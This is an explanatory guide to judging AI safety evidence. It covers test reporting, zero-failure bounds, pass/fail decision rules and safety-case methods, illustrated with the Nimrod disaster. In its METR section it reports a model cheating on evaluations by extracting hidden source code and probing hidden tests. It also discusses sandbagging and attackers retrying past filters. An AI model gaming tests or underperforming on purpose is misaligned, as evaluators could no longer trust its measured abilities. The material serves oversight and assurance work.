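In a randomised trial of mid-2025 models, 4 of 77 novices with models completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 without. The trial was too small to rule out a large effect. An unplanned analysis estimated a 1.42-fold increase in success on a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

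The trial is also weak evidence about any model released since. The researchers warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate, because models, tools and users' skill improve.

### What to state about an AI measurement

Developers report most of their safety tests in system cards, the documents they publish when they release a model. McCaslin and colleagues' *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria in six categories and includes examples of excellent reporting. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it because many reports gave outsiders too little information to judge the quality of a test. A companion paper, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), compared three spring 2025 reports on leading models with the standard. All three were published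 before the standard existed.

The first version of *STREAM (ChemBio)* covers only chemical and biological tests, but a reviewer needs much the same information about any AI measurement. The table lists the minimum to report, using the biology trial as the example.

| Item | What the developer should state | In the trial by Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact models, and any change during the test | The leading models of three companies from 26 June 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 joined on 7 August and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August. |
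| Safeguards | Which were on and which were off | Safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous content, were off. |
| Effort to draw out the capability | Prompts, tools, time, and the testers' skill | Participants had four hours of training in using language models and wrote their own prompts. |
| Number of trials | How many separate cases, and how many attempts at each | 153 people, with unlimited attempts at each task |
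| Scoring | The criteria, who applied them, and what the scorers knew | Staff who did not know which group a sample came from measured it against written criteria. |
| Exclusions | What the developer left out, and why | None from the main analysis, although 25 people left early or missed too many sessions |
| Human baseline | How people performed on the same tasks without the model | 76 people with the internet but no language models |

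A test with the safeguards off shows roughly what an attacker could get from the model after defeating them, while a test with the safeguards on shows what an ordinary user would get, so neither can replace the other. If a developer reports a reassuring score in a system card without saying whether the safeguards were on, the reviewer should probably ignore the score until the developer clarifies.

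Effort is harder to describe, and developers have an incentive to try less because that makes the model look safer. A low score on a test of dangerous skills may mean that the model lacks the skill, or that the testers used clumsy prompts and gave up after an hour. In the biology trial, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of their cells might have helped them get better advice. That was realistic for novices, but it may be weak evidence of what a determined expert could extract. The developer should report the hours spent, the tools supplied and the testers' experience, and should claim only what the test showed, writing "two virologists failed to obtain a working protocol in 30 hours" rather than "the model cannot produce a working protocol".

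The tasks were very hard for beginners, who had a success rate of 5.2% with the models and 6.6% without them. Without the baseline of 6.6%, a reader could mistake the low success rate for evidence that the models were poor teachers. A useful baseline has people of similar skill do the same tasks, with the same time limit and scoring.

### When nothing goes wrong

Safety tests often finish with no failures. This result puts an upper limit on the failure rate but doesn't show that the rate is 0%. The FDA prefers confidence intervals to significance tests when companies compare the safety of drugs, partly because an interval shows how imprecise an estimate based on a few rare events can be.

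The limit for a clean run is easy to derive. Suppose that each trial fails with the same probability p, and that the outcome of one trial tells us nothing about the next. A single trial goes well with probability 1 − p, so all n trials go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

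If the true failure rate were any higher than this, fewer than one test in 20 would come out clean.

Taking logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is roughly 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, the exact formula gives 0.99% and the shortcut gives 1%. The developer can therefore write, "No failures in 300 trials (95% upper bound on the failure rate: about 1%)." The failure count is measured, while the bound is inferred from it and holds only if the assumptions do.

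Stronger claims require many more trials. To claim a failure rate under 0.1%, the developer needs 2,995 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 with one failure. Even at a rate of 0.1%, a million such requests a year would result in 1,000 failures.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, and in AI testing they often aren't. Suppose the 300 requests are really ten ideas, each worded 30 ways. If the filter blocks one wording of an idea, it will probably block most of the others, so testing them adds little information. At the extreme, if all 30 versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the developer has effectively run ten trials and the upper bound is 26%.

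Most tests lie between these extremes. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of each group of related trials and r is the correlation between outcomes within a group. With groups of 30 and a correlation of 0.2, 300 trials count as about 44 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 7%. If a test has no failures, every outcome is the same, so the developer can't estimate the correlation from it. The developer has to estimate it from an earlier test that did produce failures or, to be cautious, count only the distinct ideas.

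The formula also fails for attackers, because it describes requests drawn at random from a fixed collection. An attacker reads the refusal, changes the wording and tries again, and when something works he can reuse it or post it online. Even without learning from refusals, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts at a failure rate of 0.1% per attempt has a 63% chance of at least one success, and after 3,000 attempts the chance is about 95%. An attacker who does learn from each refusal should do considerably better.

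For deliberate attacks, the developer should not present 3/n as a bound on the risk. A more informative report would state how many people attacked the model, how skilled they were, how long they had, whether they could see the model's responses, and what they achieved. "Twelve experienced testers found no way past the filter in 400 hours" is a measured result, and a reviewer can compare those testers with the attackers the developer expects.

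Imperfect scoring also weakens the bound. If the graders notice only half of the harmful responses, a run of 300 in which they flag none supports a bound of about 2%, not 1%.

Repeated testing can mislead reviewers even more, because a developer can present a lucky result as evidence of safety. If the true failure rate is 1%, a run of 300 trials has about a 5% chance of showing no failures. A developer that repeats the run until it sees no failures has a better than even chance of succeeding within 14 runs, without improving the system. If the plan fixes the number of runs and the report includes all of them, the reviewer will also see the runs with failures.

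### Deciding whether a result passes

Every measurement has some uncertainty, so a result close to the pass mark can be hard to classify as a pass or a fail. The laboratory standard ISO/IEC 17025 therefore requires a laboratory that declares a pass or fail to state its decision rule, meaning how it took that uncertainty into account. *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), published by ILAC, the global association of accreditation bodies, explains the options.

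Suppose a filter is allowed to let through at most 5.0% of harmful requests. In testing, it lets through 4.6%, with a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points at about 95% confidence, so the true rate is probably between 4.0% and 5.2%.

Under simple acceptance, the tester compares the result with the limit. Since 4.6% is below 5.0%, the filter passes.

The alternative is a guard band, a safety margin inside the limit. Testers often make the margin equal to the uncertainty. Here that lowers the highest acceptable result to 4.4%, so the same filter, measured at 4.6%, fails.

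Neither verdict is a mistake. If the errors follow a normal distribution, there is about a 9% chance that the true rate exceeds 5.0%, which one rule allows and the other does not. Simple acceptance allows a chance of up to 50%, reached when the result falls exactly on the limit. A guard band equal to the uncertainty keeps the chance below 2.5%, but it also makes the tester reject more filters that actually meet the limit.

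ILAC also describes a rule with four outcomes. Under this rule, the filter would get a "conditional pass" because the result is within the limit but part of the uncertainty interval is outside it. This is more informative than a bare pass, provided the summary includes the word "conditional".

On its own, simple acceptance would pass a result of 4.6% whether the uncertainty was 0.6 points or 6 points, so a sloppy test would do as well as a careful one. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from Britain's national accreditation body, explains in an appendix why simple acceptance criteria cannot by themselves define a valid decision rule. One remedy is to cap the uncertainty, which in one of ILAC's examples must be less than a third of the tolerance.

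Guard bands, by contrast, give developers a reason to run larger tests. If sampling error is the only source of uncertainty, a margin of 0.6 points requires about 4,900 requests. In the smaller test, 18 of 430 requests got through. That score of 4.2% is better, but its uncertainty is about 1.9 points, so the filter would need to score 3.1% or less to pass with a guard band. It therefore fails by more than it did in the larger test. To pass at 4.6%, a developer would have to send about 11,000 requests, and the rate would have to hold.

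The direction of the margin depends on which error is worse. When police measure a driver's speed, they allow a margin in the driver's favour, because they need to be nearly certain he broke the limit before fining him. In a safety submission, the burden of proof usually falls on the applicant, which is a reason to set the margin against the applicant.

The parties should agree on the rule before the test. In this example, the choice of rule decides the verdict, so a developer that already knew its score was 4.6% would have a strong reason to argue for simple acceptance. The laboratory's report must identify the rule, the results it applies to and the specification those results meet or fail.

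ISO/IEC 17025 also separates opinions from results. "The filter let through 4.6% of the requests" is a result, and "the filter passes under simple acceptance" is what the standard calls a statement of conformity. "The filter is good enough for use in schools" is an opinion, which needs evidence about schools that the test didn't provide. ILAC notes that a laboratory must specifically authorise the people who make statements of conformity or give opinions. AI developers could copy this by naming the person responsible for each judgement in a system card.

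### How scoring can change the number

Sometimes the uncertainty in a result comes mainly from a scoring choice. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon" by giving it software tasks that take skilled people different lengths of time. The 50% time horizon is how long a task takes skilled people when the model succeeds at it half the time.

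GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. METR therefore had to decide what a cheating attempt was worth, and it published the answer under three different treatments:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
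|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 20 times the lowest, and all three come from the same runs of the same model. If a safety policy required extra precautions for models with a horizon above 24 hours, whether it applied to this model would depend on the scoring rule.

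Discarding the doubtful attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval extends to more than a year of continuous work. Excluding data because of how the model behaved is rarely neutral, since the model may behave differently on hard tasks than on easy ones.

The three ways of handling cheating also measure somewhat different things, as do different ways of handling extra painkillers in a drug trial. Counting cheating as failure measures how well the model solves tasks within the rules, which is what someone deciding whether to rely on its work would want to know. Counting it as success measures how often the model can get a passing score by any means. Someone worried about a model that pursues its goals by forbidden methods might learn more from that figure, or from the cheating rate itself.

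METR already had a standard method, so it could have published 11.3 hours and mentioned the cheating in a footnote. It chose to show all three values and said that none was a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It also noted that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so even the cheating rate belongs partly to the test. (OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post. METR says that the review led to no changes in its conclusions.)

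METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A developer citing the conclusion in a submission should give that basis and not present the 11.3-hour figure as the evidence for it.

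## Arguing from the evidence to the safety claim

A test result can be accurate and well reported and still leave the reviewer wondering what it has to do with safety. If an AI model solves 3 of 60 hacking puzzles, the applicant has to explain why that means a criminal can't use it to attack a water company. A safety case sets out this explanation step by step, so that the reviewer can find any step that is wrong.

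### Building the case

A common way to argue from evidence to a safety claim is a six-step method that Tim Kelly developed at the University of York in the 1990s. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) applies it to an insulin pump.

1. State the claim: the pump is adequately safe for routine use.
2. Define its terms. The pump is the device in the design document, in the form that wholesalers receive. Routine use is what the user's guide describes, for the conditions in the treatment guidelines. "Adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable.
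3. Choose a strategy for supporting the claim, in this case to deal with each credible hazard in turn.
4. Define the strategy's terms. The credible hazards are the ones in the hazard log, the manufacturer's running list of things that could harm a patient.
5. Carry out the strategy by writing a sub-claim for each hazard. The log has three: blood sugar that is too low, blood sugar that is too high, and infection. Each sub-claim then goes back to step 1.
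6. Stop when a claim is specific enough for a record to support it directly, and cite the record.

The sub-claim about low blood sugar might divide into claims about the motor, the dose calculation and the alarm, and a test report might directly support the claim about the alarm.

Hawkins finds the problems in steps 2 and 4, which look routine. The design document may not match the pump that the factory makes, and hospital staff may use the pump in ways the guide doesn't describe. In his example, the log also leaves out allergic reactions to the materials, a hazard known from experience with infusion pumps.

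For an AI model, the setting includes the version, the safeguards, who has access, and how long the case remains valid. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketch a case for an imaginary model that anyone with a free account can use. They allow for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and tools, plus some further training. Once the model improves beyond that allowance, the developer has to write a new case.

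### Two notations

Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, recommends diagrams because readers may need several attempts to work out an argument in prose, and cross-references interrupt the text. It adds that a diagram has to suit its readers. Numbered paragraphs are probably better when the argument is short and the reviewer has never seen the symbols.

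Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has six kinds of element and two kinds of arrow. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 3)* (2021) gives the full rules. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) has only three kinds of element. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) chose CAE for *Safety case template for frontier AI* because newcomers find it easier to read.

| Part of the case | In GSN | In CAE |
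|---|---|---|
| The statement to be shown | Goal (rectangle) | Claim |
| The reasoning | Strategy (parallelogram) | Argument |
| The record | Solution (circle) | Evidence |
| Setting and definitions | Context (box with rounded ends) | No separate element, so the author puts them in the claim or in a table of definitions |
| An assumption | Oval with the letter A | A "side-claim" attached to the argument, with no evidence beneath it |
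| An undeveloped claim | Small diamond under the goal | No separate element, so the claim simply has nothing beneath it |

GSN's sixth element is a justification, an oval with the letter J, which explains why the author chose a particular claim or strategy.

The last two rows of the table matter most to a reviewer. In CAE, a claim with nothing beneath it could be a deliberate assumption or unfinished work, so the author should state which it is. SCSC calls claims that still lack evidence "aspirational" and regards them as normal during a project, provided that someone reviews them critically. Without that review, staff may look only for evidence that the claims are true.

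### A small argument about an AI model

Suppose a developer has to rule out one kind of harm before it releases a model. In numbered paragraphs, with invented details, the argument might look like this:

> We claim that a technical person with no security training, using model 3.0, cannot find flaws in a water plant's control software as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. This claim covers paying customers who use the model through the developer's website and cannot retrain it, and the case expires on 1 December. We tested the model on 60 puzzles that require the same skills as the real work. The lowest score that any apprentice achieved with only the internet was 12 (memo 7), so anyone who could do the work as well as an apprentice would solve at least 12. Model 3.0 solved 3 on 4 June (test log 22), and no prompt or tool available to these customers would raise its score to 12 (memo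 8), so it cannot do the work as well as an apprentice. The argument relies on an untested assumption that the customer contributes no more than the employee who supervised the model in the test.

Each support can fail in a different way. The score may be wrong, perhaps because the model crashed and the log counted the unfinished puzzles as failures. The developer then has no result and must rerun the test.

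If the coverage is wrong, the score is accurate but measures the wrong skill. The puzzles might all involve websites, for instance, while water plants run old industrial controllers. Repeating the same puzzles would shrink the margin of error but would not make the score better evidence for the claim.

If the model wasn't tested at full ability, its result of 3 out of 60 is a minimum, but the developer has presented it as a maximum. A customer who connects the model to a code-search tool might get 20 out of 60.

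The assumption could fail because a person and a model sometimes do better together than either does alone. Testing it would require an experiment with human participants, like the biology trial by Hong and colleagues.

None of these failures would show that the model is dangerous, but any of them would leave the claim without support.

### The published template for cyber risk

Goemans and colleagues build a much larger version of the same argument. Their top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber security risk if deployed. They support it with an "inability" argument, which holds that the model isn't capable of causing the harm even without safeguards.

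They first divide attacks into conventional and novel ones. For conventional attacks, the developer lists "risk models", each a combination of an attacker, a method and a target, and then tests at least the easiest. They reason that a model unable to help with the simplest attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. People usually learn easy things first, but AI models sometimes fail at simple tasks and succeed at difficult ones, so the developer should defend its choice of the easiest attacks.

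Nobody can safely test a model on a real power station, so the developer substitutes proxy tasks. The template uses capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver looks for a string of text hidden in a computer system. They are easy to score because the solver either finds the string or doesn't. The developer has to show that the puzzles predict real skill and that the pass mark is set correctly. The developer would ideally set the mark by having non-experts and apprentices attempt the puzzles, although volunteers may lack a criminal's motives and patience.

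The lowest part of the template concerns whether the testers saw the model's best performance, which they may have missed by not trying hard enough. Modest effort may be enough if the attacker is an amateur, but if the attacker is a government, the testers need good tools, many rounds of prompting and further training of the model on similar tasks. A government might also train the model on a secret collection of software flaws that the testers don't have, so Goemans and colleagues suggest a cautious pass mark.

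The model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought that current models were very unlikely to be capable of it, but anyone using the template now has to make that judgement again. Training the model on correct solutions should reveal hidden ability, but this can fail if the examples are poor or don't suit the way the model solves problems.

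The template relies on three lists being complete but includes no evidence that they are. It assumes that every attack is either conventional or novel, that only the tasks and pass marks matter about a proxy test, and that weak effort and sandbagging are the only important reasons for underestimating a model. Only the first assumption is true by definition.

The weakest branch is probably the one on novel attacks. A developer can't test for an attack that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on monitoring after release, a protocol for revising the safety case and an emergency protocol for taking the model offline. The protocols are only intentions until somebody uses them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) also object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that this branch connects evidence directly to a claim without an argument. The missing argument would have to explain why noticing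 an attack after release keeps the risk acceptable. Goemans and colleagues concede that harm could occur before monitoring catches it, and that a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose staff co-wrote the template, describes it as a proof of concept. AISI believes a full case would also cover matters such as safety culture and staff training.

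### When the model is capable

A developer cannot rely on an inability argument once the model scores above the pass mark. Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out three alternatives in 2024. In a control argument, the developer claims that safeguards prevent the harm. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model could cause the harm but reliably behaves well. In a deference argument, the developer relies on the judgement of AI advisers it has reason to trust.

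Feakins and colleagues treat the papers by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues as the start of research on AI safety cases. This is fair for general-purpose models, though engineers had published safety case templates for autonomous vehicles by 2021. Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments a developer could make, and focus on the decision to deploy and on catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Buhl and colleagues describe the document's scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. They also describe the process, in which a developer writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator decides. Both papers support using safety cases for AI by pointing to other industries that use them, so it matters how well safety cases have worked there.

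### Keeping safety apart from confidence

Suppose an insulin pump has an alarm that sounds when the dose is too high, and a qualified engineer tested the alarm. Both facts belong in the safety case, but only the alarm prevents an overdose. The engineer's qualifications are a reason to trust the test result.

In 2011 Richard Hawkins, Tim Kelly, John Knight and Patrick Graydon proposed putting such facts into two separate arguments. The risk argument contains only what plays a direct part in causing or preventing harm. The confidence argument gives the reasons for believing the risk argument. In a GSN diagram, a marker called an assurance claim point shows where the two connect. In the pump example, one marker leads to an argument that the design document matches the pump as manufactured.

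Authors who mix the two tend to produce long, rambling arguments, and a reviewer can read twenty pages on staff training and software audits without noticing that nothing prevents an overdose. A simple way to sort the facts is to ask of each one whether the patient would be any safer if it were different. For example, the alarm would work no differently if the engineer had no qualifications.

Sorted this way, an inability argument has only one risk claim, that the model lacks the skill. The coverage of the tests, the effort of the testers and the accuracy of the log are reasons for confidence. Goemans and colleagues attach these as side-claims to the same tree as the risk claims. That is acceptable for a simple inability case, but once the developer adds a filter and account checks, which do prevent harm, the reader needs to see the risk claims and the reasons for confidence separately.

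### Putting numbers on confidence

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) ask for judgements of both how safe the system is and how confident the applicant can be in that assessment. An aircraft maker might claim with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one per billion hours, meaning it would expect one in 20 such claims to be wrong.

If a claim must be true whenever all its supports are true, confidence in the claim should be at least the probability that all the supports hold. Suppose a reviewer grants the assumption about customers and is 90% confident in each of the other three supports: the score, the coverage and the full ability. If these are independent, the probability that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%. It is 70% if the possible errors never occur together and 90% if they always do. With 12 independent supports at 95% each, it is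 only 54%, so a reviewer can find every step of a long argument convincing and still be close to undecided about the claim.

Deciding where the 90% should come from is harder. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking how much a piece of evidence adds to belief in the claim, and whether it fits the opposite claim just as well. Suppose the reviewer starts out 50% confident that the model lacks the skill, and a model without the skill would score low 95% of the time. If the testers made little effort, a model with the skill might also score low 40% of the time. A low score should then raise the reviewer's confidence to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.40), or about 70%. If serious effort cuts the 40% to 5%, the same score should raise it to 95%.

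Researchers have worked on quantifying confidence since the 1990s, often with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins conclude that two decades of research on this and related topics have not produced a new theoretical understanding of the field.

Work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, has not got much further. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as simply true or false and leave probabilities for later research. They also avoid a numerical limit on risk because nobody can yet evaluate one reliably. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues does include a limit, a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this by observation would take 30 million years without such an event, so the figure would have to come from a chain of estimates.

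Bloomfield and Rushby think that random testing and attacks by hired testers give very low confidence when nobody understands how the model works inside. They recommend adding a "guard", a component that checks the model's behaviour and is simple enough for engineers to analyse properly. Until better methods exist, confidence numbers might be most useful to developers internally, for deciding which support to strengthen first.

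### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, has criticised safety cases for years. Her main complaint is that they invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and neglect evidence that it isn't. She also objects when teams write the case after finishing the design, or only to satisfy a requirement for a document.

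Haddon-Cave's Nimrod review described similar problems. The aircraft's safety case was full of errors and missed the key dangers, and the people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe.

Habli and colleagues accept that confirmation bias is a real risk but reject any criticism that assumes engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. Hawkins proposes that after writing each level of the argument, the team should stop and list the ways it could be wrong, then answer them or change the design before continuing. The challenges stay in the finished case, where the reviewer can read them. SCSC adds that an applicant who finds evidence against a claim should revise the claim or the argument, and never omit the evidence.

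These measures should help, but the team that wants approval still chooses the challenges, and it could appear thorough by answering only weak ones. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a counter-case, which argues that the system is unsafe. This would probably be more convincing if someone with nothing to gain from the release wrote it.

### Do safety cases work?

Habli and colleagues report that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases improve safety. The main study, a 2017 NASA report, relied on published literature and interviews with about a dozen practitioners. Accounts of successful projects are little more than detailed anecdotes, and some engineers argue that the money would be better spent on strict technical standards. Habli and both co-authors work at York, where much of the method originated, so they are unlikely to be hostile to it.

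They reply that missing evidence doesn't show that safety cases fail. Nobody is likely to pay to build the same railway twice, once with a safety case and once without. Most other safety activities also lack this evidence, because accidents are rare and projects differ. They think it is more useful to ask whether safety cases work better than the alternatives, and in what circumstances.

That is a reasonable defence, but a government that requires safety cases for AI would still be acting mainly on plausibility and professional opinion. Buhl and colleagues note that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective. Drug regulators would give little weight to such testimony, and reviewers of AI should be cautious with it too.

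### Risk reports instead

Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* that AI companies should publish risk reports rather than safety cases. A risk report would gather all the significant evidence about catastrophic risk at a company, including incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees and risks that the company can't rule out. It would give the strongest arguments for and against danger, but would not have to reach a conclusion about the level of risk. Outside experts would review both the report and anything the company removed before publication.

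Greenblatt objects to safety cases partly because he expects researchers who have to argue that a model is safe to think less clearly about whether it is. He also expects a company without a good safety case to release the model anyway, so the staff would be under pressure to produce a flattering one.

Greenblatt raises the objection that the burden of proof should be on the developer, and that a risk report seems to remove it. Companies can also avoid looking for bad news. "The company can't show that this is safe" sounds like a reason to stop, whereas "there is no compelling evidence of danger" sounds like permission to continue. Greenblatt agrees about the burden of proof but doubts that a poor safety case would make anyone act. He wants companies to admit when they can no longer argue convincingly for safety, and perhaps to include a safety case in the risk report for others to criticise.

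Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case already collects evidence about risk throughout development, so Greenblatt's criticism applies to the versions AI researchers have proposed. A commenter on *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* points out that safety cases will probably accompany new releases, while a company could publish a risk report at any time. This difference matters if a model is dangerous while only the company's own staff are using it.

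The choice between a safety case and a risk report depends largely on whether the reviewer can block the release. A regulator with that power needs an argument it can accept or reject. If it received only evidence with no conclusion, it would have to construct the developer's case itself. When the company makes the decision, outsiders learn more from a risk report, because they can't stop the release and mainly need to know what could go wrong. Greenblatt's suggestion of including a safety case in a risk report would serve both kinds of reader but make the document longer.

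### Testing at the end

Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases more broadly, including the cyber template, for treating a model as safe because the developer tested it before release and found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because engineers made careful decisions from the first design onwards, and tests such as bird strikes are only one part of the argument.

Traditional safety engineering starts with hazard analysis, the search for ways the system could cause harm. Engineers then try to remove each hazard, reduce the risks they can't remove, and record who accepts the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues sketch this process for a model that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The hazard begins with dangerous material in the training data. The developer can't remove all of this material, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests,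 adds further safeguards because that training is imperfect, and records the remaining risk. In their GSN example, each hazard has controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

Aviation accidents give their criticism some support. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, accidents to modern aircraft have happened because the safety requirements didn't address the hazards, and none has resulted from a failure to check that the system met those requirements. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the requirements didn't address a fault in a single sensor. An AI developer could likewise pass every test it wrote and miss a hazard it never considered.

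Clymer and colleagues say that their framework could be adapted to decisions about training, and Goemans and colleagues include monitoring after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this but find the coverage limited. Their own example is also only an illustration, and its evidence comes from published research instead of the records of one model.

The comparison with aircraft is also limited because an engineer can usually calculate what a thicker turbine blade will do, but nobody can predict as precisely what a model will be unable to do after the developer removes certain documents from its training data. The developer should record the decision to remove them, and the reasons, in the safety case. To claim that the removal made the model safer, the developer would still need to measure the effect, for instance by training two small models, one with the documents and one without,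 and giving both the same test. Applying the result to the full-size model would be an inference that needs its own argument.

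## Finding the gaps and stating them

A safety case may lack the most important fact because nobody looked for it, or because someone found it and didn't pass it on. Both happened with the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the independent review, said in a speech that the fire started in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

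The causes of the loss of Nimrod XV230 went back decades. In about 1969 the manufacturer fitted a duct that carried very hot air from the engines. The manufacturer's successor connected an extra air-conditioning unit to the duct in about 1979 and fitted permanent equipment for refuelling in flight in about 1989. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* concluded that fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on the duct. If so, nothing on the aircraft had broken. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* notes that the valve and the duct worked as designed and that the crew flew the aircraft correctly.

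Regulations introduced in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. The contractor, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, the Ministry of Defence's project team carried out the third, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work finished in 2005. Haddon-Cave believes that a careful safety case would have identified the fire hazard and prevented the accident.

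BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Some were both, including Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot-air duct. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had completed the task. According to Haddon-Cave, it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified, many of them with only a vague recommendation of "further work".

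A careful reading of BAE's reports would probably have revealed the problem, but the project team didn't do one, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The project team later classified H73 as "tolerable". When the UK government's *The Nimrod Review* came out in October 2009, BAE Systems acknowledged failings in how it had applied its internal procedures, and apologised, in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009).

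The safety case also contained false statements, which a list of open hazards would not have revealed. It claimed that a fire detection and suppression system protected the area where the fire later broke out, but that area had no such system. It also claimed that the hot-air duct was used only while the engines were starting, but crews used it throughout the flight.

The Nimrod safety case put the likelihood of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours. The Military Aviation Authority compares this with service records, which showed about 30 leaks a year in 1988 and one a fortnight, or 26 a year, by 2006. If the estimate applied to a whole aircraft, 26 leaks a year would require 26 million flying hours, or almost 3,000 aircraft in the air day and night, but the RAF had only a few dozen Nimrods. Anyone with the maintenance records could have done this calculation quickly.

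### Asking what would make it fail

To find gaps, the applicant should ask what would make each part of the safety case fail. Suppose an AI developer claims that fewer than 5% of its customers' harmful requests get a harmful response, because a filter screens them.

The applicant should ask whether a claim covers everything that could cause the harm. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people often draw the boundary of a system too narrowly, around the equipment or the algorithm, and forget the people who use it and the service that delivers it. They mention CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty software update crashed computers around the world in 2024. The filter's developer might ask what happens if an update reaches only half of its servers, so that some customers get the new model with the old filter.

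To check a step in the argument, the applicant should assume all the evidence is correct and look for a way the conclusion could still be false. For example, if every test request was a single message, the filter might do well in the test but badly with customers who spread a request over ten messages.

The most important check on an item of evidence is whether the record matches what is really there. The Nimrod safety case relied on insulation to keep the surface of the hot ducts cool, but some parts of the ducts had no insulation, and elsewhere it had gaps or was in poor condition. Anyone who inspected an aircraft could have seen this. The developer should likewise check that the filter is switched on in the product customers use.

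The authors shouldn't look for gaps alone. A Nimrod crew member could have corrected the claim about the duct immediately, but operators at RAF Kinloss didn't know the original safety case existed, according to Office for Nuclear Regulation guidance that reproduces much of Haddon-Cave's criticism. For an AI model, the people to ask might include the staff who answer customers' complaints, the engineers who run the servers and anyone who found a way past the previous filter.

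Incident records are another good place to find gaps. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, the same type of duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thinks this should have been a "wake up call". Crews already knew that fuel could spill out during refuelling and run back along the fuselage.

This method starts from what the applicant has written down, so it is weakest at finding hazards that nobody has thought of. Incident reports from other companies help a little because they include hazards those companies did not foresee.

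### From a gap to a doubt that someone can settle

In safety engineering, an assurance deficit is a gap in knowledge that limits confidence in a safety claim. The University of York's *Managing assurance deficits* points out that every system has some, since nobody can know everything about a system and its surroundings. A defeater is a specific reason a claim, or the step that supports it, might be false.

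"Nobody has tested the filter under heavy load" is an assurance deficit, while "When the filter's server is overloaded, requests go straight to the model" is a defeater. Turning assurance deficits into defeaters is worthwhile because an engineer can find out whether a defeater is true.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a method called Assurance 2.0, in which the people writing a safety case look for defeaters, or reasons to doubt its argument, and record them in the case. They aim for an "indefeasible" case, meaning one that no credible new information would overturn. For example, a defeater might be that a filter could let requests through when the server is overloaded. If an engineer overloads the server and the filter still holds back every request, she has refuted the defeater, and both the doubt and her answer stay in the case for the reviewer. If some requests get through, the developer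 has to fix the filter or narrow the claim.

Sometimes nobody can close a gap in the evidence before the regulator decides. The University of York lists four ways to manage such a gap, or "assurance deficit": change the design or the requirements, restrict how people use the system, gather more information, or accept the risk. A restriction can be temporary. The developer might admit 500 customers at first, and more once it has seen how well the filter works.

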